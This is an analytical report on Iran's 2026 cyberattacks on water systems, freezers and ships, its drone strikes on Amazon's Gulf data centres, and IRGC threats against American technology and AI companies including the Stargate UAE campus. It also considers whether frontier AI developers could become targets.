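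The FBI responded by seizing four web addresses Handala used to publish its messages. Handala then leaked several old photos of the FBI's director, Kash Patel, and said it had hacked his personal email account. The timing suggests retaliation, although the hackers could have stolen the photos earlier. The leak was embarrassing, but there is no sign that it disrupted the FBI's work.

When the ceasefire began, Handala announced that it was postponing attacks on the United States but would continue to attack Israel. This suggests that the war influenced its choice of targets. It is weaker evidence that attacks fell, because the group may not have done what it said.

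Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial systems, told Klepper that hackers would use the ceasefire to turn from regional targets to American organisations that had contributed to the war, including data centres, technology companies and defence contractors. Attacks on American targets did increase in the summer, but the publicly known victims were mostly water systems and shops.

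### Water systems

On 7 April, a day before the ceasefire, American agencies warned about attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. Hackers affiliated with Iran had broken into controllers at local governments, water utilities and energy companies, and changed the data that operators saw on their screens. CSIS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* notes that the agencies reported disruption and financial losses but not the number of victims.

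CSIS names CyberAv3ngers as the suspected attacker. The group presents itself as hacktivist, but analysts think it belongs to the IRGC's Cyber Electronic Command. The US government has linked it to the 2023 attacks on Israeli-made controllers at American water utilities. CSIS warns that the group has a history of exaggerating its attacks.

More attacks on American water systems followed in the summer, in July according to Satter and Stargardter and in August according to NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties* (2026). NPR reports that American officials and security experts believe Iranian hackers were responsible, which is a much weaker attribution than a published government finding with evidence. The attackers' reasons are not publicly known.

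The campaign has since grown. In December, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the hackers had moved from one manufacturer's equipment to several manufacturers'.

### Freezers on American military bases

In late August, freezers failed within days of each other at six or more commissaries (the grocery shops on American military bases), including one at Fort Irwin in California. In one case, someone appeared to have changed the freezer controls overnight, and the food spoiled.

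The Pentagon is treating freezer failures at military bases as a suspected hack (Satter, Vicens and Stewart, 2026, *Pentagon treating military base freezer malfunctions as suspected cyberattack, officials say*). Officials suspected hackers linked to Iran but had not fully confirmed the link (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials suspect Iran in series of cyberattacks on military base freezers*). As of 29 October, officials had not publicly established what caused the failures or who was responsible (Parry, 2026, *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained*).

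### Refrigeration in France and across Europe

On the night of 11 October, hackers overrode the temperature controls on commercial refrigerators across France. France's Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre counts about 700 affected shops and at least 15 fires. The victims included large supermarket chains, butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing cooperatives (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). The same hackers also attacked equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, causing moderate disruption.

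One French supermarket owner estimated that the total cost could reach tens of millions of euros. A total of €30 million would be small for the French economy, but it would average about €43,000 per shop, a serious loss for a butcher.

A second wave in early November hit businesses in at least 11 European countries, including British meat suppliers, and three sites of France's national blood service. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Denies It's Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets* (2026) reports that hackers turned some freezers up to 55°C. It counts nearly 100 affected shops, but this must exclude most of the French shops hit in October.

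On 9 November France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the IRGC that American agencies identify as CyberAv3ngers. French investigators found text in Farsi, along with tools and servers that the hackers had used to scout other industrial equipment. They named two of the unit's commanders in their report. Paris prosecutors requested international arrest warrants, and the foreign ministry summoned Iran's ambassador.

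This is the firmest attribution of the war's attacks on industrial equipment, because it comes from France's cybersecurity agency, military cyber command and intelligence services and does not rely only on who the victims were or when the attack happened. But hackers can plant text in a foreign language, as Sandworm's impersonation of other countries' hackers in 2018 showed, and Satter and Stargardter could not establish exactly how the French reached their conclusion. Iran, which routinely denies carrying out malicious cyber operations, had not publicly responded by that evening.

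It is less clear why Iran would attack French shops, and the attackers gave no publicly known reason. France was not one of the countries bombing Iran, and the French cybersecurity agency describes the incident as part of a campaign against French interests that is at least six years old. An IRGC unit had already defaced the website of the satirical newspaper Charlie Hebdo and tried to hijack advertising screens during the 2024 Paris Olympics. Iran might therefore have attacked France in some way even without the war, but sabotage on this scale was new.

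### Did Russia attack the freezers?

Before France published its findings, many people suspected Russia. Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, claimed credit for the European attacks, but some analysts doubted their claims. The Kremlin denied involvement on 5 November.

Pro-Russian hacktivists often exaggerate, so their claims were weak evidence. A better reason for suspicion was that US prosecutors had accused a pro-Russian group of disabling refrigeration at a Californian meat-processing plant. Some researchers also told the Financial Times that hackers with ties to Russia were probably involved, citing the freezers on American bases in August.

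But American officials suspect Iran of attacking those bases. If the same hackers were behind both, the August attacks would point to Iran rather than Russia. The American and French suspicions may not be independent, since US Army investigators have been working with French police on the European outages.

The French report does not cover the November wave. EU officials called that wave deliberate but did not blame anyone. NPR reports that American officials and security experts blame Iran for it too.

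Recorded Future, a security firm that tracks CyberAv3ngers as GreenJuliett, is more cautious. It thinks the group or an affiliate was probably behind two recent waves of attacks on European industrial systems. But *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the firm has not independently linked the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks. Its judgement may therefore rely on similarities between the attackers' methods or on other investigators' evidence. Iran is the best-supported suspect for the November wave, but the public evidence against it is much stronger for the October wave.

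### Ships

In August, the US Coast Guard and the FBI sent a specialist team aboard two foreign commercial ships bound for American ports to respond to a cyberattack. By November, the US government had intelligence that hackers had broken into as many as 50 ships. Officials are investigating a possible link to Iran but have not confirmed one. Reuters' *U.S. Probes Suspected Iranian Cyberattacks on Up to 50 Ships, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes the targets as energy tankers.

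An American official told NPR that the hackers broke in through known flaws in FortiGate devices, which manage firewalls and VPNs and are common in shipping. The official said they then moved from a ship's office network to the network that controls its machinery. They could have interfered with propulsion, steering, navigation or cargo, but the official gave no example of them doing so.

The Coast Guard and the FBI said there were no current reports of operational disruption or danger to crews. Some crews had noticed email problems or could not log in, and at least one ship had an extended communications blackout. One affected ship was a tanker carrying liquefied natural gas, which has to stay very cold, so interference with the ship's controls could be dangerous.

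If Iran was responsible, it had an obvious reason to choose tankers, because the two countries are fighting over control of the Strait of Hormuz. But the hackers may instead have scanned for vulnerable devices and happened to find them on ships. A list of all the victims attacked through the same flaws, on land and at sea, would help show which explanation is right.

### How the mix changed from June 2025

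CSIS divides Iran's wartime hacking into four types. The list dates from the spring of 2026, before the attacks on freezers and ships, but it is still useful for comparing the two wars.

| Type | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic disruption | Mostly claimed DDoS attacks on websites | Wiped systems at Stryker; tampering with industrial controllers and freezers |
| Espionage to support the fighting | Hacked cameras in Israel | Hacked cameras again; spyware posing as an app for finding bomb shelters |
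| Pre-positioning, or gaining access for later use | Some earlier access to American networks, apparently unused | Backdoors at American companies; use of some older access |
| Information operations | Exaggerated claims and threats to leak data | Hacked signs at Israeli railway stations; the leak of Patel's photos |

The biggest change was that attacks became more disruptive. In June 2025 the typical attack on an American company briefly took down a website. In 2026 hackers erased data and changed how machines worked, which spoiled food and started fires.

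Iran had used similar methods before. It wiped computers at Saudi Aramco in 2012, and CyberAv3ngers tampered with water controllers in 2023. According to CSIS, the access used in the attacks described in the April warning dates back to January 2025. Iranian hackers therefore seem to have had access to some American networks during the June 2025 war without using it for any publicly known disruption. This suggests that Iran became more willing to cause damage, rather than newly able to.

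It is hard to tell whether the number of attacks increased. CSIS saw only a slight rise by the spring and thought Iran's activity was notably similar to its peacetime activity. The summer and autumn attacks suggest a further rise, but there is no public count with a baseline. Mueller says Iranian groups have also become less vocal in recent months, so counting their claims would be even less reliable than in 2025.

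### Why these victims?

Exposed equipment explains more of the attacks than anything else. The CSIS analysis describes the attacks on controllers as unsophisticated and says they exploited basic weaknesses. The manufacturer of many of the French refrigeration units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software. The official who discussed the ships with NPR said "basic cyber hygiene" could have dealt with the flaws.

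The attackers have also become less selective about whose equipment they target. In 2023 they singled out an Israeli company's controllers, but the 2026 attacks involved equipment from Danfoss of Denmark and Schneider Electric of France, neither of which has an obvious connection to the war. The attackers were probably looking for any machine they could control, so buying a particular refrigerator could be enough to make a company a victim.

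The hackers may have chosen the commissaries for their links to the American military. Random attacks on exposed freezers across the United States would probably have hit mostly civilian shops, so failures at six military bases within days suggest a deliberate choice. However, one agency runs the commissaries, and they may share equipment and settings, so a hacker who got into one might easily have got into the others. CSIS also mentions a data breach at a more obvious military target, the defence company Lockheed Martin, and analysts have linked that breach to Iranian hacktivists.

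CSIS argues that Iran attacks essential services largely for their symbolic value, to show that it can reach into an enemy's country. It says Iran accepts or even wants harm to bystanders because frightened citizens may press their leaders to end the war. This fits Handala, which publicised the attack on Stryker and leaked the FBI director's photos. It fits the freezer attacks less well, because an attack demonstrates Iran's power only if people know that Iran did it, and for weeks many Europeans suspected Russia. However, silence makes it easier for Iran to deny responsibility, and spoiled food can frighten people who don't know whom to blame.

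### Do the attacks matter?

Nikita Shah, who wrote both CSIS analyses, argued in the spring that Iran's cyberattacks were "noise" that caused local damage and were unlikely to change the course of the war. She thought air strikes and Iran's internet shutdown had probably weakened its hackers, and that missiles were quicker to use than cyberattacks and did more harm. Destructive hacking tools also lose much of their value once defenders have seen them.

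Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, gave Sabin a more alarming assessment in December. He said Iran's hackers had become more capable and more willing to act, and were now operating at "a different level".

Nakasone spoke after the attacks on freezers and ships, and he was addressing a different question from Shah's. Iran's hackers could have become much more dangerous to companies without affecting who wins the war.

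Shah's main argument has held up. In December the two governments were still fighting over the Strait of Hormuz and the American blockade, and there is no sign that the cyberattacks changed either side's position. The US Defense Department estimated in November that the war had cost it $48.3 billion. A French loss of even €50 million would be roughly a thousandth of that. Iran may have hoped that spoiled food would make European governments more accommodating, but the first result was that France's foreign minister threatened it with further EU sanctions.

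She underestimated how much Iran's hackers would do later in the year, although she allowed for an increase if Iran recovered its infrastructure and internet connection. Nakasone is right that something has changed, but the evidence that Iran's hackers are more willing to attack is stronger than the evidence that they are more able to. Security experts thought the French attack had been easy to carry out, and an American official told NPR that the attacks on ships were "not sophisticated". Iranian hackers are also starting to use AI models, which may make them more capable. But Sean Tufts of the industrial security company Claroty, who told Sabin that Iran has "taken the gloves off", thinks geopolitical events are driving more of the increase than AI is.

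Even if unsophisticated attacks won't decide the war, they could kill someone by starting a fire in a shop or disabling a freezer at a blood bank. Companies with old equipment still have reason to worry about them.

### Did Iran hack any technology companies?

There is no publicly confirmed Iranian intrusion into OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other frontier developer during the war. It is less clear whether Iran breached other technology companies. Stryker is a technology company in the broad sense that it makes medical devices. Axios does not name the American companies with backdoors, so they could include software or internet firms. Klepper reports that pro-Iranian hackers tried to target data centres in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, but does not name the owners or describe any damage.

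Technology companies were more often involved as suppliers. Hackers abused products made by Danfoss, Schneider Electric and Fortinet to attack the customers who used them. The poisoned Axios package reached OpenAI in a similar way.

Data centres could be vulnerable in a similar way, because they depend on industrial equipment for power and cooling. An attacker who can raise the temperature of a supermarket freezer might be able to do the same to a server room, although there is no public report of Iran trying this. Iran's known damage to data centres in 2026 came from physical strikes.

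## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres and its threats against AI companies in 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Over the next five weeks, Iranian media and commanders published two lists of technology companies that Iran might attack, and threatened a campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. Hardly any of the named companies have suffered a confirmed attack since. Amazon, which suffered the most, was not on the better-known list.

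### The strikes on Amazon

On 1 March, the day after the war began, AWS told customers that "objects" had struck one of its UAE data centres and started a fire, 404 Media reported. The next day, AWS said in a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

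AWS divides each of its regions, such as the UAE, into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply, so a fire or power cut in one zone should not affect the others. Careful customers keep copies of their data in more than one. If each of a region's three zones had a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and the failures were independent, two zones would fail on the same day about once in 900 years. But an air attack can hit several zones at once. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the March strikes took out two of the UAE's three zones and impaired one in Bahrain, so the usual recovery plans failed.

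Counts of the damaged sites differ. *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026), by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, gives three in the UAE and one in Bahrain, but describes only two direct hits in the UAE. Amazon's figure of two in the UAE and one in Bahrain is the best for the first attack.

Later counts can be higher because Bahrain came under attack again. On 23 March Amazon told Reuters that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). Alkira, an AWS customer, logged trouble in a second Bahrain zone at about that time (*Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region*, 2026). The first zone had been out of service since 1 March. Counting zones instead of buildings also changes the total, since one zone can contain several data centres.

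The damage lasted much longer than that from a typical cyberattack. On 30 April AWS said restoring the two regions would take several months, and it suspended billing there, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). The database company MongoDB told customers, in *Impaired Cluster Operations*, that their systems in Bahrain were not running and could not be moved elsewhere or restored from backups held in that region.

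On 15 September AWS gave up on recovering any data stored only in the UAE zone where it had first reported the fire (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported permanent losses of customer data in both countries. AWS said most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach.

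### Two lists of targets

The IRGC initially told state media that it struck the data centres to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Strikes would be a poor way to learn this unless Iran expected military systems to fail along with the cloud. The IRGC has also said that it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

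RUSI leaves open whether Iran's surviving leaders or a more junior commander chose the targets, and considers the question largely irrelevant to the strategic issues. The question matters more for predicting the next strike. If a junior commander acted alone, the lists that followed may have been partly an attempt to justify the commander's decision.

On 11 March, Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the IRGC, published the first list of what it called "enemy technology infrastructure". The Register's *Iran plots 'infrastructure warfare' against US tech giants* (2026) reports that it named 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. They were offices, data centres and research facilities of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, an American data analysis company that works closely with Western militaries. Euronews' *'Enemy technology infrastructure'* reports that Tasnim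 chose most of the sites because they developed AI systems or coordinated cloud services for the region.

On 31 March the IRGC issued its own list, this time of companies rather than addresses. It named 18:

- **American technology companies:** Apple, Cisco, Dell, Google, HP, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir
- **Other American companies:** Boeing, General Electric, JP Morgan and Tesla
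- **Companies in the UAE:** G42, an AI company, and Spire Solutions, a cybersecurity company

The IRGC said it was threatening American technology and AI companies because they were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). It said it would attack one of the companies' facilities for every assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. It told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre of them to evacuate.

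The IRGC's list included Google and Meta, which both train their own AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon was also missing, although The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) included it. The IRGC did not explain the omissions.

### The threat to Stargate

Three days later Iran threatened Stargate UAE, OpenAI's data centre project in Abu Dhabi, by name. The $30 billion project is the first gigawatt of the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned five-gigawatt site that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest such project outside the United States. OpenAI and SoftBank's partners in Stargate UAE are Cisco, G42, Nvidia and Oracle, all of which were on the IRGC's list, as w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) notes.

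In a video of 3 April, IRGC spokesman Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities if the United States damaged Iran's power infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate*. The video moved from a blurred satellite view of the desert to sharp night-vision footage of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi. Iran had not singled out Stargate by name before, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

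Unlike the list of 18, this threat was meant to deter Washington from bombing power plants. OpenAI could not have satisfied Iran by changing its policies or dropping a customer, because Iran's condition had nothing to do with the company's conduct. Stargate gave Iran leverage because it was expensive and belonged to an American partnership with a nearby state.

The campus's location probably added to the risk, because a missile meant for Al Dhafra Air Base could also threaten the campus. Two people told Reuters that the campus is near the base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

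### What Iran claimed to have hit

Iran then claimed several more strikes on data centres, with much less confirmation than in March.

| Date | Iran's claim | What others said |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 April | It struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and "destroyed" Amazon's in Bahrain | A source confirmed damage to Amazon's operations; Dubai denied the Oracle strike |
| 21 July | It destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles | Bahrain said it intercepted the attack and did not mention Amazon |
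| 24 July | It hit Amazon's data centre in Bahrain again | No known confirmation |

Reports of the April attack on Amazon are fairly well supported. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack caused a fire at a company, which it did not name. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial Times source for the damage to Amazon. *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (Business Today, 2026) identifies the building as the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms company, which hosts Amazon Web Services systems. A local company can therefore become a target because of an American customer or partner.

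The evidence for the claim about Oracle is much weaker. bne IntelliNews could not verify it, and Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in wars, records the Dubai government's denial. Dubai had a commercial reason to play down any damage, but Oracle did not report any either.

The July claims are hard to check because there was little left to disrupt. Some social media users said an AWS status page listing Bahrain as "disrupted" proved the 21 July strike, but International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026) points out that the page had shown this status since 1 March. Iranian state media reported another hit three days later, in PressTV's *IRGC hits US base in Kuwait, Amazon data center in Bahrain* (2026). By then the IRGC had twice claimed to have destroyed Amazon's facilities in the country.

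### Why name these companies?

The IRGC accused all 18 companies together and gave no evidence about any individual company. It could have named a company for at least three reasons: the company works for the American or Israeli military, it has a visible building within range, or the Gulf states' economies depend on it. The New Arab's *Iran just threatened to attack US companies* (2026) describes each of the 16 American companies, so readers can compare these explanations.

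| Possible reason | Good examples | Poor fits |
|---|---|---|
| Military work | Boeing's aircraft and bombs; Palantir's targeting software; Oracle's cloud services | Apple, JP Morgan and Tesla |
| A building within range | Dell's and Boeing's regional headquarters in Dubai; Intel's factory in Israel | None, since all 16 operate in the region |
| Value to Gulf economies | Microsoft's $15 billion of investment in the UAE; the Stargate partners | Palantir |

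Military work best fits the IRGC's stated reason, and The New Arab describes such work by 13 of the 16 firms. Google, for example, has a $200 million agreement with the US Defense Department to develop AI, and Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion contract to supply AI and cloud services to the Israeli government and military. But some of the firms' military work, such as supplying laptops or aircraft engines, is very different from helping to choose whom to kill. Palantir comes closest to what the IRGC described, because reports have linked its software to targeting in Gaza and in the war with Iran.

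The IRGC may have had other motives for the three companies that fit poorly. JP Morgan has offices across the Gulf and manages some of the region's wealth, and the IRGC had already warned in March that it might attack banks there with American or Israeli ties. Tesla is harder to explain. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, is an ally of President Trump, and Tesla owners in Israel could charge their cars for free during the war, so the IRGC may have wanted to target a famous company that it associated with Trump and Israel.

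G42's inclusion looks like a message to the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls the company, which leads the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for advanced American chips. The campus therefore represents both the country's alliance with Washington and its plans to depend less on oil.

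Nearly every large American company has an office in Dubai or Tel Aviv, so being within Iran's range explains little about which companies were on the list. Range seems to explain more about what Iran hit, because data centres are large, fixed buildings and Bahrain and the UAE are just across the Gulf. No strike on Palantir has been confirmed, even though Tasnim had published the location of its Tel Aviv office and the company matched the IRGC's accusation better than Amazon did.

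Range may also help explain why the IRGC left out OpenAI on 31 March, since Stargate UAE was not yet operating. But Iran threatened the unfinished site three days later, so range cannot be the whole explanation.

### How many of the threats came true?

The list of 18 companies is a useful test of how well public threats predict attacks, because it has names and a deadline. In the 60 days from the announcement, which ended on 30 May, Oracle seems to have been the only company on the list with confirmed physical damage. The Tribune's *UAE* reported that debris from an interception fell on the front of Oracle's building in Dubai Internet City on 4 April, and that the Dubai authorities called the incident minor. News Arena India reported no fire and no significant structural damage.

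It is unclear whether the Iranian projectile was heading for Oracle. The number of listed companies targeted in confirmed attacks is therefore zero out of 18, or one if the debris is included. Both figures appear unchanged in early December.

These counts are probably incomplete, especially for cyberattacks. Nobody publishes a full record of attacks on the 18 companies, and a company that finds an Iranian intruder in its network may not announce it. The counts exclude the wiping of Stryker's systems because it happened earlier in March, before the IRGC published its list, and because Stryker was not on the list.

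The 60 days were also an unfair test, because a ceasefire began on 8 April, a week after the deadline. The period since fighting resumed in July is a better one. Iran has had almost five months to attack the listed companies, and its best-known claims of strikes on data centres in that time concern Amazon.

The risk to the companies may have been significant even though the count of attacks was low. If each of the 18 companies had independently faced a 15 percent chance of attack, the chance that all of them escaped would have been about 1 in 20. The risks weren't independent, because one ceasefire protected every company, so the 18 outcomes are weaker evidence about the risk than 18 independent outcomes would be. The threats may also have reduced the damage by giving companies time to send staff home and governments a reason to protect the sites.

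Still, the list was a bad guide to which company Iran would attack next. It left out Amazon, and Iran hit Amazon's operations in Bahrain the day after publishing it. Tasnim's earlier list did better because it included Amazon, which suffered two more confirmed disruptions within three weeks, but that was already predictable from the strikes of 1 March.

No strike on the Stargate campus has been publicly reported either, although there was good reason to take the threat seriously. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued on 9 April that it was more than rhetoric, because the IRGC had already struck commercial data centres.

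The threat came closest to being tested in July, when the United States struck Iran's unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Iran said it attacked Amazon in Bahrain in retaliation, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The strike may not have met Zolfaghari's condition because the plant was unfinished, but Iran chose a target it had hit before over the one it had threatened in the video.

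Companies therefore seem able to learn more from Iran's threats about which kinds of buildings are at risk than about whose buildings will be hit. A cloud provider with servers in Bahrain had good reason to worry in April, whether or not the IRGC had named it.

### Why a strike does not steal a model

A missile strike on a data centre can stop a model from running there, but it can't give Iran a copy of the model's weights. To steal the weights, someone has to send the file elsewhere or carry away the drives that hold it, and a fire makes both harder. Some AWS customers permanently lost data, but destroying the equipment did not give Iran that data.

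The developer would normally have other copies of the weights and could run the model elsewhere. Its main problem would be finding enough computers. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people underestimate how scarce computing capacity for AI already is. At Stargate's overall price per megawatt, 200 megawatts of capacity would cost about $6 billion, and replacing it could take many months.

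Users might notice slower service or tighter usage limits while the developer looked for replacements. If the last saved copy of an interrupted training run was stored elsewhere, the developer could usually resume from it and lose only the work done since.

A strike could indirectly make theft easier. Engineers moving data to another country in a hurry might give too many people access to it, and damaged drives might leave the building without proper supervision. There is no public evidence that Iran has exploited either opportunity. The strikes fit retaliation and pressure on the Gulf states much better than substitution, because a state that wanted to steal model weights would have reason not to destroy the data centre holding them.

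### What companies and governments changed

Amazon advised customers to move out of the region, but it has not abandoned its own sites there. In September AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update on restoring its services in the coming months.

Some companies reduced the risk to their staff. Meta closed its Tel Aviv office in March, and JP Morgan told employees in the region to work from home. The New Arab describes both steps as responses to the war, and Meta closed its office before the IRGC's deadline, so the list probably was not the main cause.

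The UAE has made the largest known change of plan. Six people told Reuters in September that the government was revising the design of the AI campus, which it had planned as a single site of about 26 square kilometres. The first phase was going ahead near the air base with some added protection, while the rest would probably be spread around the country.

Officials were also considering several ways to protect the buildings:

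- interceptors and electronic jamming against drones and missiles
- blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling
- underground halls, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains

Spreading the campus out would limit the damage from any one strike. If the UAE divided the five gigawatts equally among ten sites and one were destroyed, it would lose a tenth of the capacity instead of possibly all of it. But it would then have ten sites to defend, and air defences are expensive. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

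G42 and OpenAI disclosed less than Reuters' sources but did not contradict them. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making "good progress" on the infrastructure.

The war has not stopped investment in the Gulf. In September, the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centres. Humain still plans more than six gigawatts of capacity and says it is on schedule. Work continued at the Abu Dhabi campus after the state-backed builders took steps to protect workers at the height of the war.

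*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the developers had completed the campus's first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts. That is a fifth of the capacity planned for Stargate UAE and 4 percent of that planned for the whole campus. It is not clear whether OpenAI has started using the buildings.

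## Could a dispute over AI itself make frontier developers targets?

A dispute over AI is more likely to lead to spying on a frontier developer than to sabotage. Several news organisations reported in March 2026 that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the attack on Iran, but there is still no public sign that Iran attacked Anthropic in response. Secret research is a better reason to single out a lab, because so few places have it. In December Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

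There is no public case of Russia, Iran or North Korea attacking a frontier developer because of its AI work. Any forecast is therefore an inference from how they behaved in other crises.

### Military use

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Anthropic had wanted terms explicitly barring the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The United States attacked Iran the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed that US forces used Claude in the attack and were still using it afterwards.

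The Pentagon has not explained exactly what Claude did. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, mentioned summarising documents and making supply chains more efficient. According to the Pakistani newspaper The News, the Washington Post reported that Claude had a more direct role as part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The military was using that software, which analyses satellite images and other intelligence, to help find targets and decide which to hit first. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners had probably prepared many of those strikes in advance, and the reports do not show that Claude chose any particular target.

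According to American Bazaar, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that US forces had already used Claude in combat, through Palantir, in the 3 January operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Other developers have since moved closer to the military. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). As of 11 September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company lost its legal fight against the label later that month (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand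 With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the military's close ties with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. An adversary that wants to accuse an American AI company of helping the military can therefore choose almost any of them.

On 31 March the IRGC accused American technology and AI companies of helping to choose whom to assassinate. Its list of 18 companies did not include Anthropic, although reports about Claude had appeared about four weeks earlier. The list did include Palantir, whose software contained Claude. Iran struck Amazon, whose cloud the US military used to run Claude for some intelligence work.

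The timing makes it doubtful that Iran hit Amazon because of Claude. The first strike came on 1 March, when any report of Claude's use in the attack on Iran was at most about a day old. Kahn (2026) adds in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any of the US military's computing. A simpler explanation is range, since Iran's drones can reach Amazon's data centers in the Gulf but not a developer in San Francisco.

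Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Kahn that data centres will increasingly become targets of both cyberattacks and physical attacks if they become hubs for military information. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, points out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by knocking out some of its chillers.

A worse scandal than the one in March could still provoke an attack. Handala cited the deaths of schoolchildren as its reason for wiping Stryker's computers. If investigators found that a frontier model had recommended such a strike, Iran would be the most likely of the three states to react. Pro-Iranian hacktivists could flood the developer's chatbot with traffic within hours, because a DDoS attack doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems first. The first visible signs would be an outage and a claim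 of responsibility on Telegram, though the ChatGPT outages of 2023 showed that these prove little about who is responsible.

If the two countries were fighting at the time, Iran could also threaten or strike a Gulf data centre within days. The building might belong to a cloud company that had no say in how the military used the model. A wiper attack on the developer itself could come that quickly only if Iranian hackers were already inside its network.

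### Export controls and restricted models

American rules bar the sale of advanced AI chips to Russia, Iran and North Korea, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. Ynet's *Iran used American AI to track US Navy ships* (2026) reports that some users Anthropic caught misusing Claude had evaded its geographic restrictions.

The US government keeps some models from everyone. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

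A new export rule would probably change little for the three states, because existing rules already deny them so much. A country with more access to lose, such as China, would have a stronger reason to react. Yoo and Lee found that countries under export sanctions spy more, but this does not show how much one more rule would increase spying.

Still, all three states have a standing reason to want the models, and stolen weights would be useful even to a country with few chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would be enough to hold it, and 16 would leave some room to run it.

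Training the same model takes far more computation, which a thief avoids by copying the finished weights. If training takes 10²⁶ calculations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, those 16 chips would need about 500 years.

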